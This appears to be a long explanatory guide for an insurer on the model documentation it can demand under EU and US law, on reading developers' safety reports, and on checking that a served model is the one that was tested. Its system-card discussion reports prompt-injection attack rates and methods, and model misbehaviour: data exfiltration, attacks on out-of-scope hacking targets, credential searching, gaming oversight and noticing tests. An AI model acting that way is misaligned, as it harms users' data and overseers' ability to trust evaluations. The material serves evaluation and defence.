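In each case the original provider must cooperate with the new one. The July 2026 amendments made this duty much more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. An insurer that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for pricing health cover could use this rule to request information and the technical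 access needed to check it.

However, the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty concerns AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, so a company that buys access to a bare model and builds a high-risk system around it has to rely mainly on another paragraph of the same article.

That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended text explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. It exempts people who release tools and components to the public under open-source licences, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

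The Act refers to agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, which on its face suggests that the developer has to deal with that provider directly. This is harder to apply when the provider buys the model through a cloud host. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that such a company may have a contract with the host and none with the developer. It cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it has no relationship with or cannot identify, and the developer may not know that its model is part of a high-risk system.

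Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along the existing contracts, so the insurer would ask the host and the host would ask the developer. He would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk system's provider concerning that system. This would spare the insurer from tracing every supplier. But the host can pass on only what the developer gives it, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely leaves open what the developer owes the host.

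He also proposes that a supplier should have to provide only what the customer needs for a specific obligation under the Act, though the customer could ask for more if the supplier's product had a large influence on the system's risks. Under this proposal, the builder of a pricing system could ask how accurately the model reads medical records, since the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. The builder would have a much weaker case for requesting the developer's tests on biological weapons.

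Schnurr expects companies to exchange performance figures and test procedures under confidentiality agreements. He suggests that developers show more sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, but notes that Article 25 provides no stand-alone legal basis for this.

These are proposals for interpreting the Act, and the AI Office could disagree. Schnurr wrote the paper for a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft sells access to other developers' models through its cloud service, so it has an interest in how far a host's duties extend. The paper states that its views are the author's own.

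### When fine-tuning makes a deployer a developer

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the modified model, with its own duties to document it. Separately, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system, depending on how the system is used and branded, even if the company has done no training.

The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for further training at one-third of the computation used to train the original model, on the grounds that this much training would significantly change the model. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so retraining the whole model would cross the threshold at about a third of the original amount of data.

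If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the threshold would be about 5 trillion. If each of the insurer's 200,000 monthly conversations contained 1,000 tokens, it would collect 2.4 billion tokens a year. Training once on all of them would use about 0.05 per cent of the threshold amount. The European Commission also expects few modifications to qualify at present.

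A customer often doesn't know how much computation the developer used. The *Model Documentation Form* reserves that figure for authorities. If the customer cannot estimate it either, the guidelines provide fixed thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

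A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission and meet the additional duties for such models. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its own claims letters will almost certainly remain far below the threshold, so it is still entitled to the original developer's documentation and does not have to produce its own for the modified model.

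### Dates after the Omnibus

The rules on general-purpose models are already in force, but most rules on high-risk systems are not. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement starts a year later for models already on the market when the rules took effect.

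The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the date of their entry into force as 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, reports that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. Articles 13 and 25 belong to the high-risk chapter, so until those dates the insurer has to secure the same information by contract.

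### Public reports in California and New York

American state laws on the most capable models rely on developers publishing information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. The report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Unlike Annex XII, the law therefore makes some test results public. The developer can redact material to protect trade secrets or security, but it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

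The results cover a narrow set of dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as one involving a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. A report could satisfy the law without covering how a model handles private documents or insurance policies.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which lawmakers amended after its first passage to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These state laws do not entitle the insurer to a fuller version of what developers publish than anyone else receives.

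### Rules for particular buyers and uses

Federal agencies have somewhat more leverage because they can make documents a condition of purchase. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 on buying language models, mainly to implement a presidential order against ideological bias in AI. It requires agencies to obtain a model's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report unsatisfactory answers. Agencies can ask for more, including evaluations, where they need it. The memorandum gives a private insurer no rights, but a vendor that already prepares these documents for the government could easily share them with other customers.

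Colorado comes closest to giving developers a general duty towards deployers. On 14 May 2026 its governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the developer xAI delays it. The law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers, including those on insurance and health care.

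Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists what developers of this technology must give deployers. They must describe its intended uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and provide instructions for use and monitoring. They must also notify deployers of material updates, which Annex XII does not require. The list does not mention test results. The earlier law, from 2024, required developers to document how they evaluated a system for performance and discrimination.

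The insurer's assistant would probably fall outside the Colorado law if it only quoted policy clauses. If it recommended whether to pay a claim, and staff usually followed the recommendation, the law would probably apply. However, an insurer that built the tool itself might count as its developer. The statute's definitions would then determine what the company that trained the underlying model must tell the insurer.

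Deployers in Colorado also need some of this information for their own customers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain it to the consumer, and must also offer a simple way to request further details, including the system's name, version number and developer. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. An insurer that knows its model only by a general name could struggle to identify which version was used in a decision.

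Federal health rules have gone further on test results, but only for certified health-record software. Under the HTI-1 rule of 2024, developers of this software must tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how the tools performed in validation. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing this requirement, so a hospital should check the current rule before relying on it. The rule does not cover a claims assistant that is not part of certified health-record software.

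Banking and insurance regulators have made the buyer responsible for getting information from the supplier. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advised banks to obtain test results and information on limitations from the vendors of their models. Many states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which regulators expect insurers to examine their AI suppliers and, where possible, negotiate audit rights. A supplier that refuses does not break these rules, though it may lose the customer.

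### What the insurer can demand

The table assumes that the insurer built its assistant on a hosted model and operates wherever the rule in question applies.

| Item | Recipient | Legal source | Date in force | Can the insurer demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description of the model, its data and how to integrate it | Companies that build the model into a system | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | 2 August 2025 | **Yes**, unless the open-source exemption applies |
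| Further information on relevant capabilities and limitations | The same companies, normally within 14 days of a request | EU Code of Practice, Transparency chapter | Published July 2025 | **Yes**, if the developer has signed the Code; trade secrets remain protected |
| Results of the developer's evaluations | AI Office and national authorities, on request | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) | 2 August 2025 | **No** |
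| Instructions for use, with tested accuracy | Deployers of high-risk systems | EU AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for systems in products | **Only if** it buys a finished high-risk system |
| Technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing | Companies that become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding, modifying or repurposing an existing system | EU AI Act, Article 25(2) | Same dates as Article 13 | **Only if** it does this and the original provider has not ruled out high-risk use |
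| Information and technical access set out in a written agreement | Providers of high-risk systems | EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Same dates as Article 13 | **Only if** its assistant is high-risk; probably through the host |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public | California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | **No demand needed**; it can read the published report |
| Safety framework | The public | New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | **No demand needed**; it can read the published framework |
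| Intended uses, known limitations, monitoring instructions and notice of updates | Deployers of technology that influences important decisions | Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless the court challenge delays it | **Only if** the assistant influences such decisions and another company counts as its developer |
| Use policy, model card and user guidance | Federal agencies | Memorandum M-26-04 | Issued December 2025 | **No** |
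| Validation results for predictive tools | Users of certified health-record software | HTI-1 rule | Start of 2025; removal proposed December 2025 | **No** |
| Vendors' test results and limitations | Banks | Federal Reserve and Comptroller guidance | Issued 2011 | **No** |

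## How to read a developer's safety report

The law gives the insurer few test results on demand, so most of what it learns about upstream testing will come from the developer's system card. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, ran to 212 pages according to VentureBeat. In a document of that length, strong evidence for one claim can sit beside weak evidence for another. It is safer to judge each result separately, with the same seven questions:

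1. Which version of the model did the testers use?
2. Which safeguards were on?
3. How hard did the testers try to bring out the behaviour?
4. How many trials did they run, and how uncertain is the figure?
5. What did they compare the result with, and who chose the comparison or threshold?
6. Who ran the test, and who graded it?
7. What is missing?

Two published checklists cover most of these questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer earns full, half or no credit on each criterion, based only on information in the report itself. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to suit other fields, such as cybersecurity.

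In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend that a report cover who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. They also want auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Both checklists measure how well someone reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a badly designed test.

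### Version and safeguards

A test result is evidence about the version of the model tested. Developers often test early versions, which may be less capable than the one they release. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state whether any tested version was identical to the released one and, if none was, to estimate the difference in capability. Staufer and colleagues add that auditors should name the changes that would make their findings out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning. Even a report that does both doesn't establish whether the host serves the version it describes.

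A developer may also base a conclusion about one model partly on its assessment of another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cites the company's earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (risk from a model that pursues unintended goals), then reports no new concerning properties in Opus 5. A reader who wants the evidence for the earlier judgement also needs the Fable 5 card.

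Tests with the safeguards off show what an attacker might get from the model after bypassing them, while tests with the safeguards on are closer to what a customer will see. When one card covers both the Fable and Mythos forms of a model, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 does, the reader has to check which form each figure belongs to.

The success rate of prompt injection can differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, prompt injection succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. The insurer's assistant works in neither setting, so the insurer could not use either set of results as the rate for its own assistant.

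Removing safeguards does not always reveal more ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.40 on a test of predicting protein function. A "helpful-only" version, which the company uses for topics the ordinary model often refuses, scored 0.35. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training that removes refusals can itself make a model worse, and they recommend testing both versions.

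### Effort and repetition

The testers' effort matters most when they find nothing, because they might have found something if they had searched harder. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which giving a model tools, or letting it reason step by step, raised its benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. They ask developers to describe the prompts, tools, time limits and any extra training, because readers learn almost nothing from a phrase like "custom fine-tuning".

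A finding of zero failures means more when the developer has tried hard to cause them. In one test, OpenAI built a simulated message board that urged a model to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information, and repeatedly revised it to make it more tempting. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs, while Astra never followed them. Because the same board had worked so often on Sol, a weak test probably doesn't explain Astra's result, but the test covers only one scenario.

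A reader also needs to know how many questions a test had and how many times the developer ran it. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have moved the score. They usually want the highest score as well as the average, since one dangerous answer may matter more than many harmless ones.

The number of attempts can greatly change a result. Without safeguards, a single attack on Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the reported figure for at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance, the second figure would have been almost 100 per cent, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. An insurer therefore cannot work out the risk from a persistent attacker using the single-attempt figure alone, and needs the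 developer to report both.

### Thresholds, graders and gaps

A test score means little unless the reader knows which scores would have counted as bad. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. A developer that chooses a threshold afterwards can set it just above the model's score. OpenAI calls its thresholds for the newest and most demanding biology tests preliminary, and says it based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. This disclosure is useful, but OpenAI still set the thresholds that its own model had to stay below.

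Comparisons with older models also need care. OpenAI warns that the figures it reports for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. It also changes its graders and test questions over time, so a score in an old system card may not be comparable with one in a new card.

The grader is often another AI model. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more generously. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 Thinking to search Astra's written reasoning for signs that Astra was gaming its oversight. A developer can reduce doubt about an automated grader by having people grade a sample of the same answers and publishing how often the two agreed.

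A reader can find gaps by comparing the new card with the previous one. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to separate one model from another. That is a reasonable explanation, but one of the tests covered function-calling, in which a model requests data from another program. A claims assistant might fetch customer files this way, so the insurer would have to test function-calling for prompt injection itself.

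Developers also revise system cards after publication. Nineteen days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the card's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original tests wrongly. The insurer should therefore keep dated copies of system cards and of the documentation it receives.

Developers sometimes have a good reason for leaving gaps in a report. Publishing the details of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, so McCaslin and colleagues give full credit if the developer shows those details to an independent body and publishes a statement from that body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. When the insurer finds a gap, it should record the answer as unknown and ask about it, without assuming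 that the result was bad.

### Three results for GPT-6 Astra

Suppose the claims assistant runs on Astra. OpenAI begins the card with seven main points about safety. The first is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The sixth, which is closest to the insurer's concerns, covers prompt injection, data loss and excessive access in office work. Later, the company describes ten biological evaluations and six automated cybersecurity evaluations. It gives figures for data exfiltration in office work, meaning the release of data to someone who should not have it, in one row in each half of a table.

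Those two rows are the most relevant to the claim that the assistant never shows one policyholder another's file. OpenAI tested the model in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Astra exfiltrated data in 4.3 per cent of cases, compared with 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company then added a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user for approval. Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes fell from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, as the company says in its summary, but its rate of data exfiltration rose from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent. The table has no margins of error or task counts, but a difference of 0.2 points is probably noise. Distinguishing the two exfiltration rates with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 80,000 runs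 with the policy and another 80,000 without it.

These figures are a reason for the insurer to prefer Astra to Sol, but they do not predict the insurer's own leak rate. Multiplying 4.5 per cent by 200,000 monthly conversations to predict 9,000 leaks a month would misuse the number, because the company designed the tasks to provoke mistakes. The tests also cannot reveal faults in the insurer's own search software. The more useful finding is that instructions to ask first did not measurably reduce exfiltration by Astra, which supports limiting what the database releases rather than relying on a carefully worded system prompt.

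The second result concerns indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a claimant's invoice. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, averaged over queries. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tools, ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks. With safeguards enabled, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios, down from 27.0 per cent for Sol.

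Repetition explains only part of the gap between the two tests. If each attempt had a 0.21 per cent chance of success, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success in about 3.1 per cent of scenarios, and in fewer if the successes clustered in a few scenarios. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore probably harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's. One possible reason is that OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it internally, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting that attacker.

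Gray Swan's figure is the better guide for planning, because a dishonest claimant can submit more than one invoice. The insurer should also ask whether its host runs the safeguards used in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test. Before switching to Opus 5 on the grounds that it is four times safer, the insurer would have to confirm that both developers' models faced the same attacks with comparable safeguards.

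The third result comes from 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI gave Astra about practical knowledge someone might need to make a biological weapon. The model scored 63.33 per cent, well below the threshold of 80 per cent, which the company took from experts' most common answers. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and a refusal does not show that it lacked the knowledge. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90 per cent, above the threshold.

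The company's cautious method makes sense for a dangerous capability, and it applied its safeguards for high biological risk based partly on this result. The insurer can learn almost nothing about leaked files from the result, but it does show why the insurer has to check how a developer counted refusals in any test. A refusal usually counts as a success in a safeguard test, but if a policyholder asks whether her plan covers a particular medicine, a refusal is a failure and would count against the insurer's target of 95 per cent correct answers.

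### How much developers disclose

The Astra card is unusually detailed in places, and many reports are much less detailed. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each item in their checklist. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for stating limitations (1.30) and the scope of the evaluation (1.25). They were lowest for the testers' access and resources (0.35) and for how the developer selected and paid the testers (0.15). Quality also varied within companies, with averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

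Outside evaluators reported only slightly more than developers did. The published scores average about 0.98 for the seven reports by outside bodies and 0.80 for the 13 by developers. All seven outside reports scored zero for explaining how the evaluators were selected or paid. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and all the reports are older than the cards now in use.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 per cent had some form of model card, but only 75.2 per cent had fields specifically about safety, and 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model. The researchers did not count Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, because neither the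 model cards nor the licences mention it.

The study also found that downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the depth of models' documentation. The developer's identity was a much better guide, with cards from Meta and Google tending to contain more safety terms than those for Qwen. An insurer that left its cloud host for a popular open-weight model could not assume that other users' scrutiny had produced a thorough card.

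The survey probably makes the documentation look better than it is, because Chae and colleagues measured depth by counting keywords. A general warning that a model may produce harmful content can raise the count even if it helps no one. The researchers found that developers often write such warnings without describing how they tested the model or which failures they saw. Many also don't say whether they trained the model on another model's output, so a deployer cannot tell where its refusal behavior came from.

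### Relying on developers' own tests

Developers can run tests that outsiders cannot. To estimate how Astra would behave as a coding assistant, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work and compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. This required private records and a lot of computing power. A developer can also test versions with the refusals removed, read the model's full reasoning and fix problems before release. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings appear in the same card, had three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often said that it was being tested.

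One reason to doubt a safety report is that the developer chooses the tests, grades them and decides what to publish, and it earns money if customers are reassured. Staufer and colleagues note that companies in many industries have had strong incentives to game audits and influence the reports. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They also cite AI companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. The AI examples concern general performance, and McCaslin and colleagues treat similar conduct in safety testing as a possible future problem. They also describe the risk that teams working to a commercial deadline will make mistakes.

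Even honest testers can get different answers because they choose different tests. When OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the scope of some very hard hacking tasks, Astra never attacked it. In another simulation, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI published both results. A reader who saw only the first would probably have concluded that Astra was better at staying within its limits than the second suggests.

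Unfavourable findings deserve more trust, because a developer has little reason to invent them. For example, OpenAI discloses that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less reliably than Sol's did, and that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials in the replayed tasks. High scores for dangerous abilities are harder to interpret this way, because they are also advertising for the model's power.

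A favourable result is weakest as evidence when the developer designed the test, set the threshold and supplied the grader. The law gives the insurer little extra assurance, because the ban on misleading statements in California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, not customer files. The insurer can reasonably use Astra's workplace and prompt-injection results to choose between OpenAI's models and to decide which failures to look for, but it should not use a developer's percentage in its own risk assessment as the claims assistant's expected failure rate.

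## Whether the model served is the model that was tested

A developer's test result is evidence about the claims assistant only if the model that the developer tested is the one that answers policyholders. Three links have to hold:

- The safety report identifies one snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model. This link is missing if the report names only a product family, such as "GPT-5", or combines results from several early versions.
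- The host runs the weights of that snapshot. It can break through quantisation, substitution or an alias, which is a model name that the provider may point to a newer version.
- The rest of the served system matches the system in the tests. The developer or the host can break this link without touching the weights, by changing a system prompt, a filter or the routing, which determines which model handles a request.

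If such a change alters the system's behaviour and nobody discloses it publicly, it is a silent update.

### What developers and hosts disclose

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how much of this chain of custody an outsider can check. They used 29 questions to score nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions covered version names, change notes, retirement policies, safety evaluations and whether outsiders can monitor a model. They scored seven hosts, including AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Together AI, on a separate set of four questions.

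One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar cases had similar scores. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. When every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched current and archived documents for a counterexample.

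| Property | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names in the API include a version or date | 9 |
| The developer publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| The documentation explains how to request an exact snapshot | 5 |
| The developer lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report names the tested snapshot | 1 |
| An outsider can confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |
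| The usage policy applies to a specific version | 0 |

The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. They don't publish a way to connect their safety results to the model behind the API. The weak scores don't come from a lack of published testing, since six of the developers compare safety results between versions.

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample, but its system card does not specify which snapshot produced the test results. The card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A dated name in the card would help, but it would not prove that the same model is being served, because the model name the API returns with each answer is only the provider's own claim about what is running.

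Anthropic is the only developer that names a tested snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. Anthropic states in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

A developer can also change the model behind an alias. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over 19 months that name pointed to ten documented releases in succession. Customers could have followed the changes in DeepSeek's release notes, but an application that requested "deepseek-chat" would have moved from one model to the next without an error message.

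The same model name can also refer to different systems at different hosts. Azure OpenAI applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the two services can respond differently to the same request. Together AI serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a low-precision format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for that model. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision of each model it serves.

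A developer and a cloud host can also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, 11 months before AWS planned to stop serving it. During such a gap, a deployer can no longer compare its host's answers with those from the developer's own service.

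None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which model snapshot runs the chatbot. A regulator that tests the public chatbot therefore can't assume that the insurer receives the same model through the API.

A low score reflects missing disclosure and is not evidence that a company swapped a model. The researchers gathered their evidence before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the insurer would have to check whether the Astra card names a snapshot it can request.

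Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace vague terms such as "material change" with specific triggers. A large shift in dangerous capabilities or refusals would require new safety tests, and a smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Providers would also have to disclose, within a fixed period, any change to components such as system prompts, filters and routing. The researchers offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They acknowledge that a provider could keep its scores steady on the reference tests while the model's behaviour drifted elsewhere.

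### Pinning a snapshot and watching it

The insurer can start by pinning a snapshot, which means requesting an exact version instead of an alias. It should also log the version name returned with every answer. Pinning prevents an alias from moving the assistant to a new model, but the host can still change its filters, and the developer will eventually retire the snapshot. The insurer should repeat its own tests before moving to a replacement. Some contracts also require the supplier to give notice of changes.

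The insurer can check for unannounced changes by sending the same set of prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent over three months.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Suppose that the assistant refused 94 per cent of hostile requests when the insurer approved it, and the insurer wants to notice a fall to 91 per cent. It chooses a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if nothing has changed. It also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately:

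n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.09) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,200

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The second bracket measures how much the two refusal rates vary by chance, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. With 100 prompts per version, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points, which is larger than the 3-point change. The formula assumes a separate set of prompts for each version. Reusing the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because most of them get the same response from both versions.

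Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the insurer runs the test every week at the 5 per cent level, it can expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. It could limit the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5 per cent by testing at about the 0.1 per cent level each week, but it would then need about 2,600 prompts per version to keep the same power. It could use fewer prompts overall by running a larger test, with new prompts, only after a weekly alarm and before drawing any conclusion.

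A change in the refusal rate could come from new weights, a new filter or a different system prompt, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The insurer may not need to know the cause before suspending the assistant, but will need the host's help to identify it.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Two very different models can have the same refusal rate, so a stable rate is weak evidence that the model is unchanged. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares the complete distributions of answers with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could plausibly have come from the same source.

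The tester sends a set of prompts to the API and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model running on the tester's own machine. Both use the same settings, and each prompt gets about ten answers from each source because a language model's output varies. The tester then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is:

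distance = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the API sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If two answers match at 12 positions on average, whichever sources they come from, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from the same source still match at 12 positions but answers from different sources match at only nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether a distance is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. At the 5 per cent level, the tester rejects the claim that the sources are the same if the real distance exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

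In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that had been quantised or watermarked (altered so that their output is traceable). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model. It nearly always detected a swap between unrelated models, but its power fell to about 75 per cent for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

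In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular Llama model at a particular host. They flagged 11, even though they accepted both full-precision and 16-bit versions as legitimate. At their 1 per cent significance level, they would expect to flag fewer than one by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and Together AI passed all of its tests. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that the researchers did not share the work with any audited provider before publishing it.

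An endpoint might be flagged because its host quantised the model or implemented a setting incorrectly, so a flag does not necessarily mean that the endpoint performs worse or that the host is dishonest. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

The insurer's bigger problem is finding something to compare the host's version with. If the developer does not release the weights, the insurer has no trusted copy. It could compare the host's answers with those from the developer's own API, or this month's answers with last month's. Even if the answers matched, both sets could come from a model that differs from the one in the safety report.

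Monitoring is much cheaper if the host also returns the log probabilities of tokens, a form of grey-box access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested one token at a time and compared average log probabilities over time. They detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A test this sensitive will also detect changes that make no practical difference to policyholders, so the insurer would use it mainly to decide when to repeat its larger tests.

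### Substituting a cheaper model

Some resellers appear to sell one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which are unofficial services that resell access to models. It describes a reseller that advertised GPT-5 at the official price but returned answers matching the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open-weight model. A fingerprint is a statistical match, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence. A large cloud company probably has less to gain from such fraud and more to lose.

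Audits can detect wholesale model substitution quite reliably. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge and compares a suspect service with the official API. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17 per cent.

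A host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch, because honest hosts also differ from one another. They choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. An auditor who accepts only one configuration will accuse honest hosts, but allowing for all these variations makes the test less sensitive.

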